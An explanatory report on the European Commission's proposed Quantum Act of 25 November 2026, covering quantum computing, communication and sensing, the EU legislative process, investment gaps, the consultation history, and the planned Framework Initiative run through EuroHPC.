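# The European Union's proposed Quantum Act of November 2026

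## What quantum technologies are, and how the EU makes a law

The Quantum Act is a regulation that the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed on 25 November 2026 as COM(2026) 965. It is not yet law. The Commission wants it to turn European quantum research into an industry, secure the supply of critical parts, and move digital systems to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The proposal also lays the legal groundwork for a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, envisaged at €50 billion, which would buy stakes in European companies, including those in quantum and AI.

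Quantum physics describes how matter and light behave at the scale of atoms. Ordinary chips and lasers already depend on it, but "quantum technologies" usually means newer devices that control the states of single atoms, electrons or particles of light, or of small groups of them. The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing for its members, divides the field into quantum computing, which processes information; quantum communication, which transmits data; and quantum sensing, which measures physical quantities. Quantum simulation is closely related to computing, but European research plans often list it separately.

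These technologies are at different stages of development. The day after the proposal, the Science Media Center Germany published *Tech-Souveränität* (2026), a set of expert comments by Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues. According to its introduction, quantum computing and communication are still being researched and their uses are mostly hypothetical, while quantum sensors have found their first uses but most are still immature.

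### Computing and simulation

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. A qubit can be, for instance, a single charged atom or a tiny superconducting circuit. It can be in a superposition, which is a weighted combination of 0 and 1, with weights that physicists write as α and β. Measuring the qubit always gives either 0 or 1. The chance of a 0 is |α|², the chance of a 1 is |β|², and these chances add up to one.

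Qubits can also share a state, which physicists call entanglement. Two entangled qubits may each give 0 or 1 at random yet always give the same result, so describing either one alone doesn't capture what the pair will do. Quantum computers get their power from entanglement. A full description of 100 entangled qubits can take 2¹⁰⁰ weights, one for every possible string of 100 zeros and ones. That is about a 1 followed by 30 zeros, more numbers than any ordinary computer can store.

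Measuring a quantum computer yields only one string of bits and destroys the rest of the information, so the computer cannot simply try every answer at once and pick the best. A quantum algorithm has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers grow, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. One is the mathematical problem behind much of today's encryption, which is why a large quantum computer would threaten it. Another is simulating molecules, whose electrons are themselves a quantum system. A quantum computer could calculate, for example, how a metal catalyst speeds up a reaction, which ordinary supercomputers cannot do once the molecule gets complicated.

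No existing machine does this at a useful scale, because qubits are prone to errors. Slight inaccuracies in control and some unavoidable contact with the environment corrupt the quantum state, as *Lower overhead fault-tolerant building blocks for noisy quantum computers* (2026) explains. The work compares today's machines to vacuum-tube computers and adds that nobody has yet found the quantum equivalent of the transistor.

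*Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) puts the error rate below 0.5% for an operation on two qubits, and close to 0.1% on some machines. Errors accumulate over a calculation, so at a rate of 0.1%, a calculation of 5,000 operations has about one chance in 150 of finishing without an error, and one of 10,000 operations has about one chance in 22,000. Researchers can repeat a calculation many times and correct the results statistically, but the number of repetitions grows exponentially with the size of the calculation, so this works only for small ones. The best machines of 2025 managed fewer than 10,000 two-qubit operations, and by some estimates a broadly useful machine would need to perform about a trillion.

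Quantum error correction is the way to close that gap. It spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits, so that the machine can find and repair errors as it runs. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold and the errors are not too strongly correlated, adding physical qubits provably makes the logical error rate as low as one likes. Google has shown the effect in a quantum memory, where the logical error rate roughly halved each time its researchers moved to the next larger code. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan by US national laboratories for the Department of Energy, cites designs that need between 72 and 584 physical qubits for each logical one. It estimates that a machine with 1,000 logical qubits, able to run a billion of the harder logical operations, would need at least 100,000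 good physical qubits. Today's leading machines have on the order of 100.

How fast this will change is uncertain, but the blueprint gives dates. Bennink and colleagues think it plausible that the world's best machine will have 1 to 10 logical qubits in 2026, 60 to 200 in 2029, and 1,000 to 2,000 between 2031 and 2033. Some experiments already exceed the 2026 figure. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of only 0.0005% on Helios, a processor from the company Quantinuum.

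A count of logical qubits can mislead, however, because it does not show how long they last. Eisert and Preskill describe an earlier demonstration with 48 logical qubits in which the researchers ran only a few rounds of error checks and discarded the runs where they detected an error. That method fails for long calculations because they would have to discard almost every run. The number of operations a machine can complete before it fails matters at least as much as the number of logical qubits.

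The European Commission's *Quantum Europe Strategy* (2025), the policy paper that announced the Act, aims for machines with about 100 error-corrected qubits by 2030 and thousands by 2035. If the American projections hold, the world's best machine will reach those sizes somewhat before Europe does, even if Europe meets both targets on time.

A quantum simulator is a controllable quantum system that physicists set up to behave like another one they want to understand. Its hardware can be simpler than a general-purpose quantum computer's because it does not have to run every program a user might write. For example, physicists can hold very cold atoms in a grid of laser light so that the atoms hop and repel one another much as electrons do in a solid. They use simulators like this to study high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without loss at temperatures well above those ordinary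 superconductors need. Ordinary supercomputers cannot solve the Hubbard model, the standard simplified model of the electrons in these materials, at the size and accuracy needed to settle how the materials work.

In its strategy, the Commission says simulators have already led to breakthroughs in materials science and chemistry, and it expects valuable results from them sooner than from general-purpose quantum computers. The second claim is easier to accept than the first, at least if a "breakthrough" means something a company can sell. Eisert and Preskill also think quantum simulation may produce useful results early, but they expect those results to matter more to scientists than to industry for a while. General-purpose quantum computers can run simulations too. IBM's processors, with 127 or 156 physical qubits, are large enough for interesting experiments on materials, according to *Simulating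 Condensed Matter Physics on Quantum Hardware* (2026), but errors build up over thousands of operations and the results are still sensitive to them.

### Communication and sensing

Quantum key distribution, the best-developed form of quantum communication, gives two parties a shared secret key for encrypting ordinary messages. The sender encodes random bits in single particles of light, switching at random between two ways of encoding them. The receiver measures each particle, also switching at random, and the two then keep only the bits for which their choices matched. An eavesdropper cannot copy an unknown quantum state and has to measure the particles without knowing which encoding the sender used, which disturbs some of them. The two parties compare a sample of their bits, and if they find too many errors, they discard the key and start again.

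Hospitals in Europe have used such links in pilot projects to send each other medical data. According to the Commission's strategy, 26 member states were building national networks in 2025, and a test satellite, Eagle-1, was due for launch in 2026. Satellites are useful because optical fibre absorbs light, which limits how far a single particle can travel on the ground. China had by then built more than 2,000 km of links between cities. The technology is still at the research stage, and the EU's goal for 2030 is an "experimental" network. A "quantum internet", which would connect quantum computers and sensors through entanglement, is further off. So far, European researchers have entangled two network nodes over 10 km of fibre.

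Quantum key distribution is easy to confuse with post-quantum cryptography, which has a large place in the Act. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It runs on ordinary computers and needs no quantum equipment.

Quantum states react to the faintest disturbance. This is the main weakness of quantum computers, but it makes quantum sensors very good measuring instruments. Clocks are the clearest example. Radars and other military systems often take their time from navigation satellites, whose signals an enemy can jam or fake. In the summer of 2026 the Royal Navy reported a trial of two clocks from the company Aquark Technologies. The clocks keep time by comparing their own frequency with that of atoms at very low temperature. According to Marine Technology News' *Royal Navy Trials Quantum Clock* (2026), they supplied a radar near Portsmouth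 with the timing it would normally get from satellites, and the trial also imitated jamming and false signals.

Other sensors measure magnetic fields or gravity. Singsit (2026), in *US DIU quantum sensing flight test advances GPS-free aircraft navigation*, reports that a US defence unit has flown a magnetic navigation system that can guide aircraft over open ocean without GPS. Quantum gravimeters detect small differences in gravity that can reveal underground water reservoirs, magma chambers or tunnels. In 2025 the Commission planned to set up a network of them across Europe within three to five years, and to test one in space after 2030. The first devices have left the laboratory, but governments are still mostly paying for trials and prototypes.

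### How an EU regulation comes about

Three institutions make most EU laws. The Commission, which has one member from each of the 27 member states, writes the proposal, and in most fields only it may do so. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments sit. Both must approve the Quantum Act before it becomes law, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

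Parliament and the Council first work separately. In Parliament, a committee led by one member, the rapporteur, drafts amendments, and the full Parliament then votes on its position. In the Council, national officials go through the text article by article before ministers take over. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can block a law under this rule, but a few large ones together with a smaller ally can.

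Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission to agree on one text, and both institutions vote on that same text. If the negotiators cannot agree, the treaties provide for further readings, and the proposal fails if these end without agreement. The process commonly takes between one and three years. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024 after Parliament and the Council had rewritten large parts of it. Any detail of a proposal, including its deadlines, may change before it is adopted.

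Every EU law also needs a legal basis, meaning one or more articles of the EU treaties that give the EU power to act in the field and set the procedure. The European Parliament briefing, published five days before the proposal, listed the planned basis as Article 173, on industrial policy, and Articles 180 and 184, on research.

The Commission chose a regulation, which binds governments, companies and citizens in every member state directly, without a vote in any national parliament. A directive, the other main form, sets a result that each country must reach through its own law, which takes longer and leaves more room for national differences. The word "regulation" refers only to the legal form and doesn't imply that the act prohibits anything. As the introduction to the comments by Kettemann and colleagues points out, the AI Act is meant to contain the risks of a technology already in use,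 whereas the Quantum Act seems designed mainly to bring research results into industry and says little about standards or forbidden practices.

### The long-term budget, and grants, loans and equity

The Act names no fixed sum. Xinhua reports that future funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget and on the rules of the programmes under it. The long-term budget is a seven-year plan that caps what the EU may spend in each broad field, and the EU adopts its yearly budgets within those caps. The present plan ends in 2027 and funds quantum work mostly through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and the Digital Europe programme. The next plan, for 2028 to 2034, is still under negotiation.

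Public money can reach a company as a grant, a loan or an equity investment. For example, a young firm might need €10 million to build its next quantum processor. With a grant, it spends the money on an agreed project and does not repay it. With a loan, it must repay the money with interest whether or not the processor works, which is hard for a firm that may not have steady sales for years. An equity investor pays the €10 million for a part of the company. If the two sides agree that the firm is worth €40 million before the deal, the investor gets a fifth of the shares. The investor loses the €10 million if the firm fails, but if the firm is later worth €500 million and has issued no new shares, that fifth is worth €100 million.

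Shares usually carry votes, so equity also affects who controls a company. A shareholder with enough votes can influence where a firm builds its factory and whether it accepts an offer from a foreign buyer. This matters for Europe's quantum firms because most are small, with unstable revenue and little access to the larger sums they need to grow. The European Commission warned in its strategy that many could disappear or move abroad.

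## Why the Commission prepared a quantum law, 2023 to November 2026

All 27 EU member states have signed the European Declaration on Quantum Technologies, which dates from December 2023, well before the Commission proposed a law. According to the European Parliament briefing, they gave priority to EU sovereignty in the field and said their "ultimate aim" was to make the EU the "quantum valley of the world", a quantum counterpart to Silicon Valley. The declaration is a statement of intent and does not oblige governments to spend money or align their national programmes with one another.

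The idea of a law appeared about a year later, in January 2025, when the Commission promised both a quantum strategy and a quantum act in the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for making the EU economy more competitive. The Commission had therefore decided to legislate about five months before it published its full analysis of the problems.

The European Commission's Quantum Europe Strategy of 2 July 2025 has five priorities: research and innovation, quantum infrastructure, the "ecosystem" of companies, suppliers and investors, space and dual-use (civilian and military) technology, and skills. It argued that Europe does excellent science but fails to sell the results. National programmes duplicate one another and compete for the same few specialists. Large European companies rarely buy quantum products, so startups have few customers. Most quantum devices are still largely handmade, and the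 Commission compared quantum chips to the semiconductors of 30 or 40 years ago. It also cited a forecast that the world market would grow from €2–3 billion to €155 billion by 2040, which would reward those who learn to manufacture at scale.

The strategy set only two definite purposes for the future Act. The Act would set up the governance of a joint research initiative, in which the EU and the member states would work to a common agenda with shared targets, and encourage governments and companies to invest in production facilities. The Commission could start on much of the rest of the strategy without a new law. It planned six pilot lines (small production lines for testing how to manufacture a device) at €40–50 million each under an existing EU chip programme, along with a series of technical roadmaps. To begin coordinating research in the meantime, it also wanted to amend the rules of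 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers, so that EuroHPC could take on all quantum technologies.

### Three problems and the options for each

On 29 October 2025 the Commission opened a call for evidence, a step in which it outlines a planned law and asks for comments before it finishes drafting. The *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* sorts the problems into three "pillars". For each pillar, it lists a baseline, meaning what would happen if the EU took no new action, and one or two alternatives.

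| Pillar | Baseline | Middle option | Most ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered research | National and EU programmes continue separately | None | One EU framework with binding objectives, inside the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking |
| Too little industrial capacity and investment | Private investors decide what gets built | National and occasional EU money for a limited expansion of pilot lines and design platforms | Strategic projects with combined EU and national funding, coordinated support for pilot lines, faster permits, possibly "buy European" clauses |
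| Weak points in the supply chain | Poor knowledge of dependencies, and rules on foreign investment and exports that do not match | None | Joint monitoring of suppliers, with measures such as stockpiles, more varied sources and protection of intellectual property |

A strategic project is a quantum project near the market that, once it has this status, gets easier access to EU funding.

In a footnote, the Commission wrote that the options were indicative and implied no preference, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The opening page already states that the Act "will introduce strategic projects", which belong to the most ambitious option. Two of the three baselines also look like descriptions of failure. Under supply chains, for example, the baseline is "weak visibility of dependencies", which nobody would choose. Only the second pillar offered a real choice, because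 it included a cheaper middle option.

The Commission held no general public consultation, arguing that the subject was highly technical, most of the products were not yet on the market, and the law would directly affect only a limited number of specialised parties. Instead it planned to consult experts from governments, industry, research and standards bodies over four weeks. The call was due to close on 26 November, but the European Commission's *Commission invites contributions to shape future EU Quantum Act* (2025) gives an extended deadline of 15 December.

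The final proposal follows the most ambitious option in each pillar, at least in outline. On research, *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking would run a Quantum Europe Framework Initiative that brings national programmes under one EU strategy. The "binding objectives" are less visible. The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* uses the phrase "shared priorities", which leaves governments more discretion.

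For industry, the proposal provides for strategic projects and shared support for companies. It also goes further than the 2025 call by including a rule that favours European suppliers, as leaked drafts had suggested for weeks. In the call, the Commission wrote only that such clauses "could be explored". The proposal has no dedicated budget, however, so the tools of the ambitious option would be in place before the money to fund them.

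On supply chains, the EU would identify critical suppliers and components and try to reduce its dependence on outside suppliers, according to Xinhua. This is close to the monitoring option. The same pillar also covers the move to post-quantum cryptography, which was in none of the 2025 options. The addition weakens the Commission's reason for consulting only experts, because nearly all organisations use encryption, even though few build quantum computers.

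### From the second quarter to 25 November

The Commission's own documents gave different dates for the Act from the start. According to a European Parliament page on the file, the Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the Act for the second quarter of that year, and Agence Europe's *European Commission opens initial call for evidence to shape its legislation* gave the same date. But the call for evidence itself gave "H2-2026", the second half of the year. The officials in charge of the file may already have thought the earlier date unrealistic. Outside Brussels, it was still being repeated months later. At the end of March, The Manila Times' *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap* (2026) reported that a draft was expected in the second quarter.

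The second quarter passed without a proposal. On 3 September Thomas Skordas, deputy head of the Commission department preparing the Act, told an event in the European Parliament that he hoped to see the proposal by the end of the year but that it could slip into 2027. *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up* (Tar, 2026) attributes this to internal procedural delays. That could mean several things, because before the commissioners adopt a proposal, an internal board checks the impact assessment, and other departments comment on the text and can hold it up. Days after the event, *EU official calls for consolidation among Europe's quantum startups* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that there was no draft text and no fixed date. A 94-page proposal appeared eleven weeks later, so an unpublished draft probably already existed.

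By early November, the Act was on the commissioners' agenda for 18 November, according to The European Post's *Quantum Chip Makers Await The EU Quantum Act Due On 18 November* (2026). On 20 November, the Parliament's researchers expected it on the 24th. The commissioners adopted it on 25 November, almost five months after the end of the second quarter.

A delay of five months is minor by EU standards, but it adds to the time that Parliament and the Council will need. DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry trade association, had warned in its response to the call, *Quantum Act: Making Europe a quantum industrial powerhouse* (2025), that without substantial new money Europe could lose its most promising companies before the law entered into force.

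### The case in numbers

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, stressed its timing when she presented it in Strasbourg. The first products are reaching the market, and she believes the money spent now will decide who builds the next wave of quantum computers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU unveils Quantum Act to turn Europe's research lead into industry*).

Europe starts from a good position by several measures. About a third of the world's quantum companies are in the EU. Its governments have announced €8.6 billion in public funding, against €5.3 billion in the US, according to figures Stanciuc takes from the proposal. The Parliament's briefing ranks public investment by the EU and its member states second only to China's. In the 2025 strategy's count of quantum computers and simulators, EU and US suppliers have 39 machines each. The count ignores the machines' size and reliability,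 so it shows little more than that Europe has many suppliers.

Europe's weakness is private investment. US quantum startups raised about €7 billion in 2025, while EU startups raised €1.1 billion. Skordas put the number of European quantum startups at 78, which implies an average of about €14 million each, a small sum for a firm that has to build a clean room. The comparison probably understates the American lead because it excludes what companies such as IBM and Google spend on their own quantum laboratories. Europe has no technology companies of that size in the field.

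The gap also seems to be widening. DIGITALEUROPE quotes figures from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, showing that US quantum firms raised €2.9 billion in venture capital between 2012 and 2024, while EU firms raised €862 million. EU firms therefore raised about 30 cents for every euro that went to US firms in that period, but only about 16 cents in 2025. The two sets of figures may not count the same kinds of investment, and a few very large deals can change a single year's total. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in one round in 2025, nearly as much as all EU startups together. Still, according to another source DIGITALEUROPE cites, private investment in US quantum startups tripled between 2023 and 2024 while Europe's fell by 40%.

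The EU lags in patents, as it does in private funding. By the Joint Research Centre's count, it holds 6% of the world's quantum patents, compared with 23% for the US and 46% for China.

The Commission's strategy put public investment at more than €11 billion, compared with €8.6 billion in the proposal, but the two figures measure different things. The strategy's figure is what the EU and the member states had invested over the previous five years, with nearly €2 billion from the EU budget and more than €9 billion from national budgets. The proposal's figure is funding that governments have announced. If it excludes the EU's own programmes, it is not far from the national share of the strategy's figure. Adding the two totals together would count some of the money twice.

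The most quoted and least reliable figure comes from the strategy, where the Commission wrote that Europe attracts 5% of the world's private quantum funding and the US more than 50%. Virkkunen repeated both numbers in November 2026. Stanciuc's second article drops the word "quantum" and gives "5% of global private funding". The Manila Times reported the numbers as the share of private capital that goes to quantum computing companies, which would be an implausibly large sum. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness gives almost the same numbers for venture capital in all industries, with the EU accounting for 5% of the funds raised worldwide and the US for 52%. The Commission cited no source for its quantum percentages and referred to Draghi's report in the next sentence. The similarity may be a coincidence, or someone may have mistaken the general venture capital figures for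 quantum ones.

The percentages do not fit the amounts for 2025. If the €1.1 billion raised by European firms were 5% of the world total, that total would be €22 billion, but if the €7 billion raised by American firms were half of it, the total would be €14 billion. The percentages also imply that American firms raised ten times as much as European ones, whereas the amounts imply a little over six times. The most likely explanation is that the percentages describe an earlier period, since the Commission was already using them in July 2025. Some counts of "Europe" may also include the United Kingdom while others leave it out. The amounts are a better guide than the percentages, and the argument for acting still holds because a sixfold gap is very large.

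The evidence on supply chains is less clear than the evidence on funding. The Commission wrote in its call for evidence that critical parts, including lasers, cooling equipment and control electronics, come largely from outside the EU. Cecile Perrault, who runs the European Quantum Industry Consortium, said at the September event that 80% of the components in Europe's quantum computers come from Europe. The Quantum Insider's *Europe Looks to Quantum Act to Turn Research Strength Into Industry*, the organisers' account of the event, presents this as one of the continent's main advantages. Both statements can be true, since a machine with mostly European parts still won't run if it lacks a foreign part that nobody else makes. But they suggest quite different levels of alarm. Settling the matter would take a systematic mapping of suppliers, which was one of the things the Commission wanted the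 Act to provide.

### Whether Europe needed a law

The organisations that answered the call mostly welcomed the Act and asked for money and customers. In *Recommendations on the EU Quantum Act* (2025), BDI, the federation of German industry, calls for two or three European funds of at least €10 billion each, large enough to invest more than €50 million in a single company. It also wants governments to act as "anchor customers", whose early orders give a young firm steady income. Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, likewise asks in *EU Quantum Act* for public purchasing that shapes the market, and for a joint undertaking devoted to quantum alone. QuantERA (2025), a network that funds quantum research, supported the Act on condition that research and "widening" stay at its core. Widening is the EU's term for bringing in countries with weaker research systems.

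France and Germany later sent the Commission a joint paper with seven priorities, including public purchasing, financing and governance, according to Tar and Newman's *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany* (2026). Both countries also wanted dedicated funding.

DIGITALEUROPE argued most clearly against legislating too soon. It said that rules written now could freeze business models before anyone knows which ones work. It pointed to the AI Act, parts of which the EU was considering delaying, and recommended relying on existing general laws at least until commercial uses are more settled. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, was milder in its opinion on the strategy. It asked for a careful assessment of whether new regulation is "entirely necessary", and noted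 that the EU's laws on data protection, cybersecurity and AI might already cover quantum technology. The opinion passed by 242 votes to none, with one abstention.

But neither body opposed the Commission's plans. DIGITALEUROPE rejected the baseline for research as too weak, accepted the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking as a temporary solution and wanted a separate quantum body in the long run. It backed the most ambitious option for industry and even asked for concrete targets and deadlines for the move to post-quantum cryptography. The Committee endorsed the strategy in full and called for systematic monitoring of supply-chain risks, shared test facilities, tax incentives and indicators to measure progress. Both feared a law like the AI Act, with duties and prohibitions for the companies that develop the technology.

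The Commission replied that it intended nothing of the kind. In September, Skordas described the Act as more of an "enabling framework" than a regulation. The Act is legally a regulation, but the phrase fairly describes most of its content. Rules on how companies may build or use a quantum computer would indeed be premature while engineers are still choosing between five or six types of hardware. A shared research programme or a network of test sites doesn't carry that risk. The Committee's point about existing laws is also much weaker here, since data protection law cannot be used to coordinate research budgets or find out who makes Europe's lasers.

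Governments could in principle pool their programmes by agreement, without a law, and the Commission itself had planned to start by amending the EuroHPC rules. In 2023 governments promised to cooperate. Yet in September 2026 Tommaso Calarco, secretary of the EU's advisory board on quantum technologies, complained that they were still not pooling their resources as much as they should, and called the Act "the last train" for Europe. Calarco is an advocate for the field, so he may be overstating the urgency, but almost three years of voluntary cooperation had not solved the problem governments set out to solve. A law would at least create a permanent structure, but it could not make governments spend more, and money comes first on Calarco's own list of what Europe needs.

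Skordas said that Europe cannot afford "78 startups all on their own" and that he expects some consolidation, which means mergers or closures. But if the EU concentrates its support on a few projects too early and drops the technology that eventually wins, the damage could be worse than from duplication. BDI therefore asked the Commission to stay open to all types of hardware while directing money to areas with good chances of success, though these two requests will often conflict. DIGITALEUROPE pointed to a French programme, PROQCIMA, as a way to reconcile them. It offers five hardware companies up to €500 million in grants over ten years, reviews them every two years and gradually narrows the field to those that perform best, so officials don't have to guess the winner at the start.

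The warning about premature rules applies most directly to the parts of the proposal that would restrict choice. A public laboratory that may buy only from approved suppliers is limited to what those suppliers can build, and in 2026 nobody knows where the best machine of 2032 will come from. DIGITALEUROPE and the Committee both asked the EU to keep working with trusted partners abroad, partly because European firms need large markets and outside suppliers to grow.

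## The proposal of 25 November: research and shared infrastructure

The Act would apply to nearly all of quantum technology. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) lists computing, communication and sensors, along with research facilities and the technologies industry needs to make quantum devices. A firm that makes atomic clocks would therefore come under the same law as one that builds quantum computers.

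The proposal has three pillars, which the European Commission calls research excellence, bringing quantum technology into use, and keeping systems and supplies secure. They largely follow the pillars in the 2025 call for evidence. The Commission wants to deliver all three through the Quantum Europe Framework Initiative, a structure that would bring EU and national programmes together around shared priorities. The initiative would have to change research the most, because governments run most of Europe's quantum research separately.

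How far the EU can go depends partly on the legal basis. The three treaty articles listed in the European Parliament briefing shortly before the proposal give it fairly weak powers. Article 173 lets the EU support what governments do for industry but not harmonise national laws. Article 180 covers EU research programmes that complement national ones. Article 184 allows additional programmes involving only some member states, which have to agree to them and pay for them, though the EU may contribute. None of these articles would let the EU order a government to spend money on quantum research.

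They also fit the research pillar better than the rest of the Act. Rules on what public bodies may buy, for example, alter national law. The EU often bases such rules on Article 114, which covers the single market, and its semiconductor law, the Chips Act of 2023, combines that article with Article 173. The Commission may well have done the same in the final proposal. The choice matters because the EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that rests on the wrong articles.

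### How the Framework Initiative would work

The first step is to agree on priorities. According to IO+'s *EU Quantum Act* (2026), a Quantum Strategy Board, made up of member state representatives and chaired by the Commission, would advise on and coordinate the work. An AI news editor wrote that article under human supervision, and at least one of its dates looks wrong. It gives June 2027 as the date when the purchasing rules on post-quantum cryptography take effect, six months after the Act enters into force. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to adopt the Act by December 2026, which is very unlikely. The board is plausible, since the Chips Act created one with the same composition.

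Governments would then align their national strategies with the priorities. Reports differ on how strict this would be. The Commission's "shared priorities" sound looser than the single EU strategy in Stanciuc's account. Le Monde Informatique uses the French verb *devraient*, which can mean either "should" or "would have to". The introduction to the comments by Kettemann and colleagues mentions development and cooperation goals for the member states, as well as requirements and deadlines for adapting their quantum infrastructure and security.

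Outside the security rules, the proposal's clearest requirement is that each member state set up at least one centre to help companies use quantum technology. A government could do that without changing what its research ministry funds. Given the treaty articles, the proposal most likely means that governments would have to cooperate and take the common priorities into account, but would still choose their own projects.

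Even sharing plans could save money if countries did it early enough. Suppose three countries each plan a laboratory for testing electronics at very low temperatures. If they compare plans before they fix their budgets, one can build the laboratory and the other two can pay to use it. If they only report to a board in Brussels after that, they will end up with three laboratories. The deadline for sharing plans may therefore matter more than whether the text calls the objectives "binding".

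The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking would run the initiative and carry out the third step. A joint undertaking is an EU body through which the EU and a group of countries jointly fund projects. The Commission holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board and the participating countries together hold the other half, so neither side can decide alone. For research, EuroHPC publishes a call, has outside experts rank the applications, and awards grants to the best. For a large machine, it selects a site, signs a hosting agreement and buys the equipment. According to Stanciuc, the Act would also have EuroHPC fund grand challenges, which are contests on engineering problems that hold the technology back, and build shared infrastructure for testing and communication.

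HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatták az uniós Quantum Act tervezetét* (2026) reports that quantum chips would stay with a different body, the Chips Joint Undertaking, which funds semiconductor projects. DIGITALEUROPE had suggested a similar split a year earlier, with the Chips Joint Undertaking working on chip development, industrialisation and supply chains alongside EuroHPC.

The division between the two will be awkward in practice. In a superconducting quantum computer, the layout of the chip depends on the cooling and the control electronics around it, so a company developing all three might have to apply to both bodies and wait for two decisions. EuroHPC's experience is also in supercomputers, which is useful for quantum computing but much less so for a gravity sensor or a clock on a warship. This is one reason to want a body devoted to quantum technology, as Bitkom did.

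EuroHPC has the advantage of already existing, whereas a new body would need its own regulation, staff and budget, and could easily take two years to publish its first call. EuroHPC also seems to have begun taking over the field, since its website now lists the Quantum Technologies Flagship, the EU's main quantum research programme since 2018, among its activities.

The EU's own programmes also need coordinating. The Parliament's briefing lists three separate streams of EU money that would continue if nothing changed: Horizon Europe, a planned European Competitiveness Fund and the European Defence Fund. Each has its own rules and officials. The Commission could align these programmes more easily than it could align national governments, and it would be hard to ask France or Germany to follow common priorities if the EU's own programmes did not. EuroHPC's funding for any of this depends on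 the next long-term EU budget.

### The research network and the grand challenges

The research pillar would link institutes across Europe so that scientists could share facilities and expertise, Xinhua reports. Stanciuc's article on the launch describes the members more narrowly as "top labs". The difference matters to countries with weaker research systems. A broad network could give a physicist in Sofia time in a clean room that Bulgaria doesn't have, while a network of leading laboratories would mostly connect groups that already know each other and apply for EU grants together. The narrower network would probably produce better science per euro, but it would do little for the "widening" that QuantERA had made a condition of its support.

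The initiative would also build tools that, according to Stanciuc, no member state could afford alone, such as a quantum internet and medical scans that use quantum technology. This argument is stronger for the quantum internet, which has to cross borders to be of much use, whatever a single country could afford. France or Germany could certainly pay for a hospital scanner that picks up the brain's faint magnetic field, and the scanner would be useful within one country. The better reason to develop scanners jointly is that doctors need to test a new one on many patients in many hospitals before they can trust the results.

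The grand challenges are further along. The 2025 strategy planned two for the period up to 2027, one in computing and one in navigation, according to Particle.news' *EU Unveils Quantum Strategy to Accelerate Private Funding and Secure Communications*. EuroHPC opened the computing challenge in October 2025, inviting European startups to develop complete machines, both hardware and software, with "strong market potential" (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

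On 30 November 2026, five days after the Commission proposed the Act, EuroHPC announced the first 16 participants in the Quantum Grand Challenge. Each may receive up to €300,000 over four months, so the first phase will cost at most €4.8 million. The startups use at least five types of hardware: superconducting circuits, particles of light, trapped ions, neutral atoms and silicon. One participant, the French company Alice & Bob, uses "cat qubits", which are designed to make fewer errors, so each logical qubit should need fewer physical ones. EuroHPC JU's *16 European Startups Selected for the Quantum Grand Challenge* (2026) lists simulation and code-breaking among the uses that the company will study. The EU is therefore funding research into quantum code-breaking, which the Act's third pillar is meant to protect against.

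In these four months, the startups have to produce a technical and financial roadmap, a plan for benchmarking the machine, possible sources of revenue, and criteria for attracting private investment, according to CORDIS's *Quantum Grand Challenge*. They do not have to solve a particular engineering problem, but early prototypes are welcome as supporting evidence. Machines would come in the second phase, when EuroHPC would invite the most promising startups to apply for support under InvestEU, according to era.gv.at's *EuroHPC JU Opens Quantum Grand Challenge Call* (2025). InvestEU is a programme that uses an EU guarantee to encourage banks and other investors to finance risky projects.

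So far this looks more like a competition between business plans than an engineering contest. That may be sensible for a first round, because investors want to know how a quantum company will earn money. But it won't show which kind of hardware works best. To learn that, EuroHPC would need to set a measurable task, such as a calculation with a given number of logical operations, and have someone other than the company check the result. The benchmarking plans could be a start if EuroHPC makes all 16 companies use the same tests, so that their results can be compared.

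Selection was also slow. More than 13 months passed between the opening of the call and the announcement of the participants, over three times as long as the projects will last. A startup with enough money for one year cannot plan around such a grant. Under the Act, EuroHPC would run more of these contests, and faster selection would probably help small companies more than a somewhat larger prize.

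### Quantum computers and access to them

EuroHPC has been buying quantum computers for several years. By July 2025 it had signed hosting agreements with eight sites, in Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, according to Design & Reuse. The eight machines cost €140 million in total. The EU pays half, and 17 participating countries pay the rest. EuroHPC has also bought two quantum simulators, one for the Très Grand Centre de Calcul in France and one for the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

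These machines are small. The one in Poznań, Poland, has 20 trapped-ion qubits, and the one in Ostrava, Czechia, has 24 superconducting qubits. Bennink and colleagues estimate that a machine with 1,000 logical qubits would need thousands of times as many, so machines this small are unlikely to lead to a new catalyst. Their main value is that they give European manufacturers early orders and let researchers learn to connect quantum computers to supercomputers.

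That connection matters because many proposed programs use both a quantum computer and a supercomputer. To estimate a molecule's energy, for example, the quantum computer prepares a trial state of the electrons and measures it many times. The supercomputer calculates an energy from the measurements and sends back new settings to adjust the trial state. The two repeat this until the energy stops falling. If the machines are in different cities and have separate waiting lists, each round may take hours instead of seconds.

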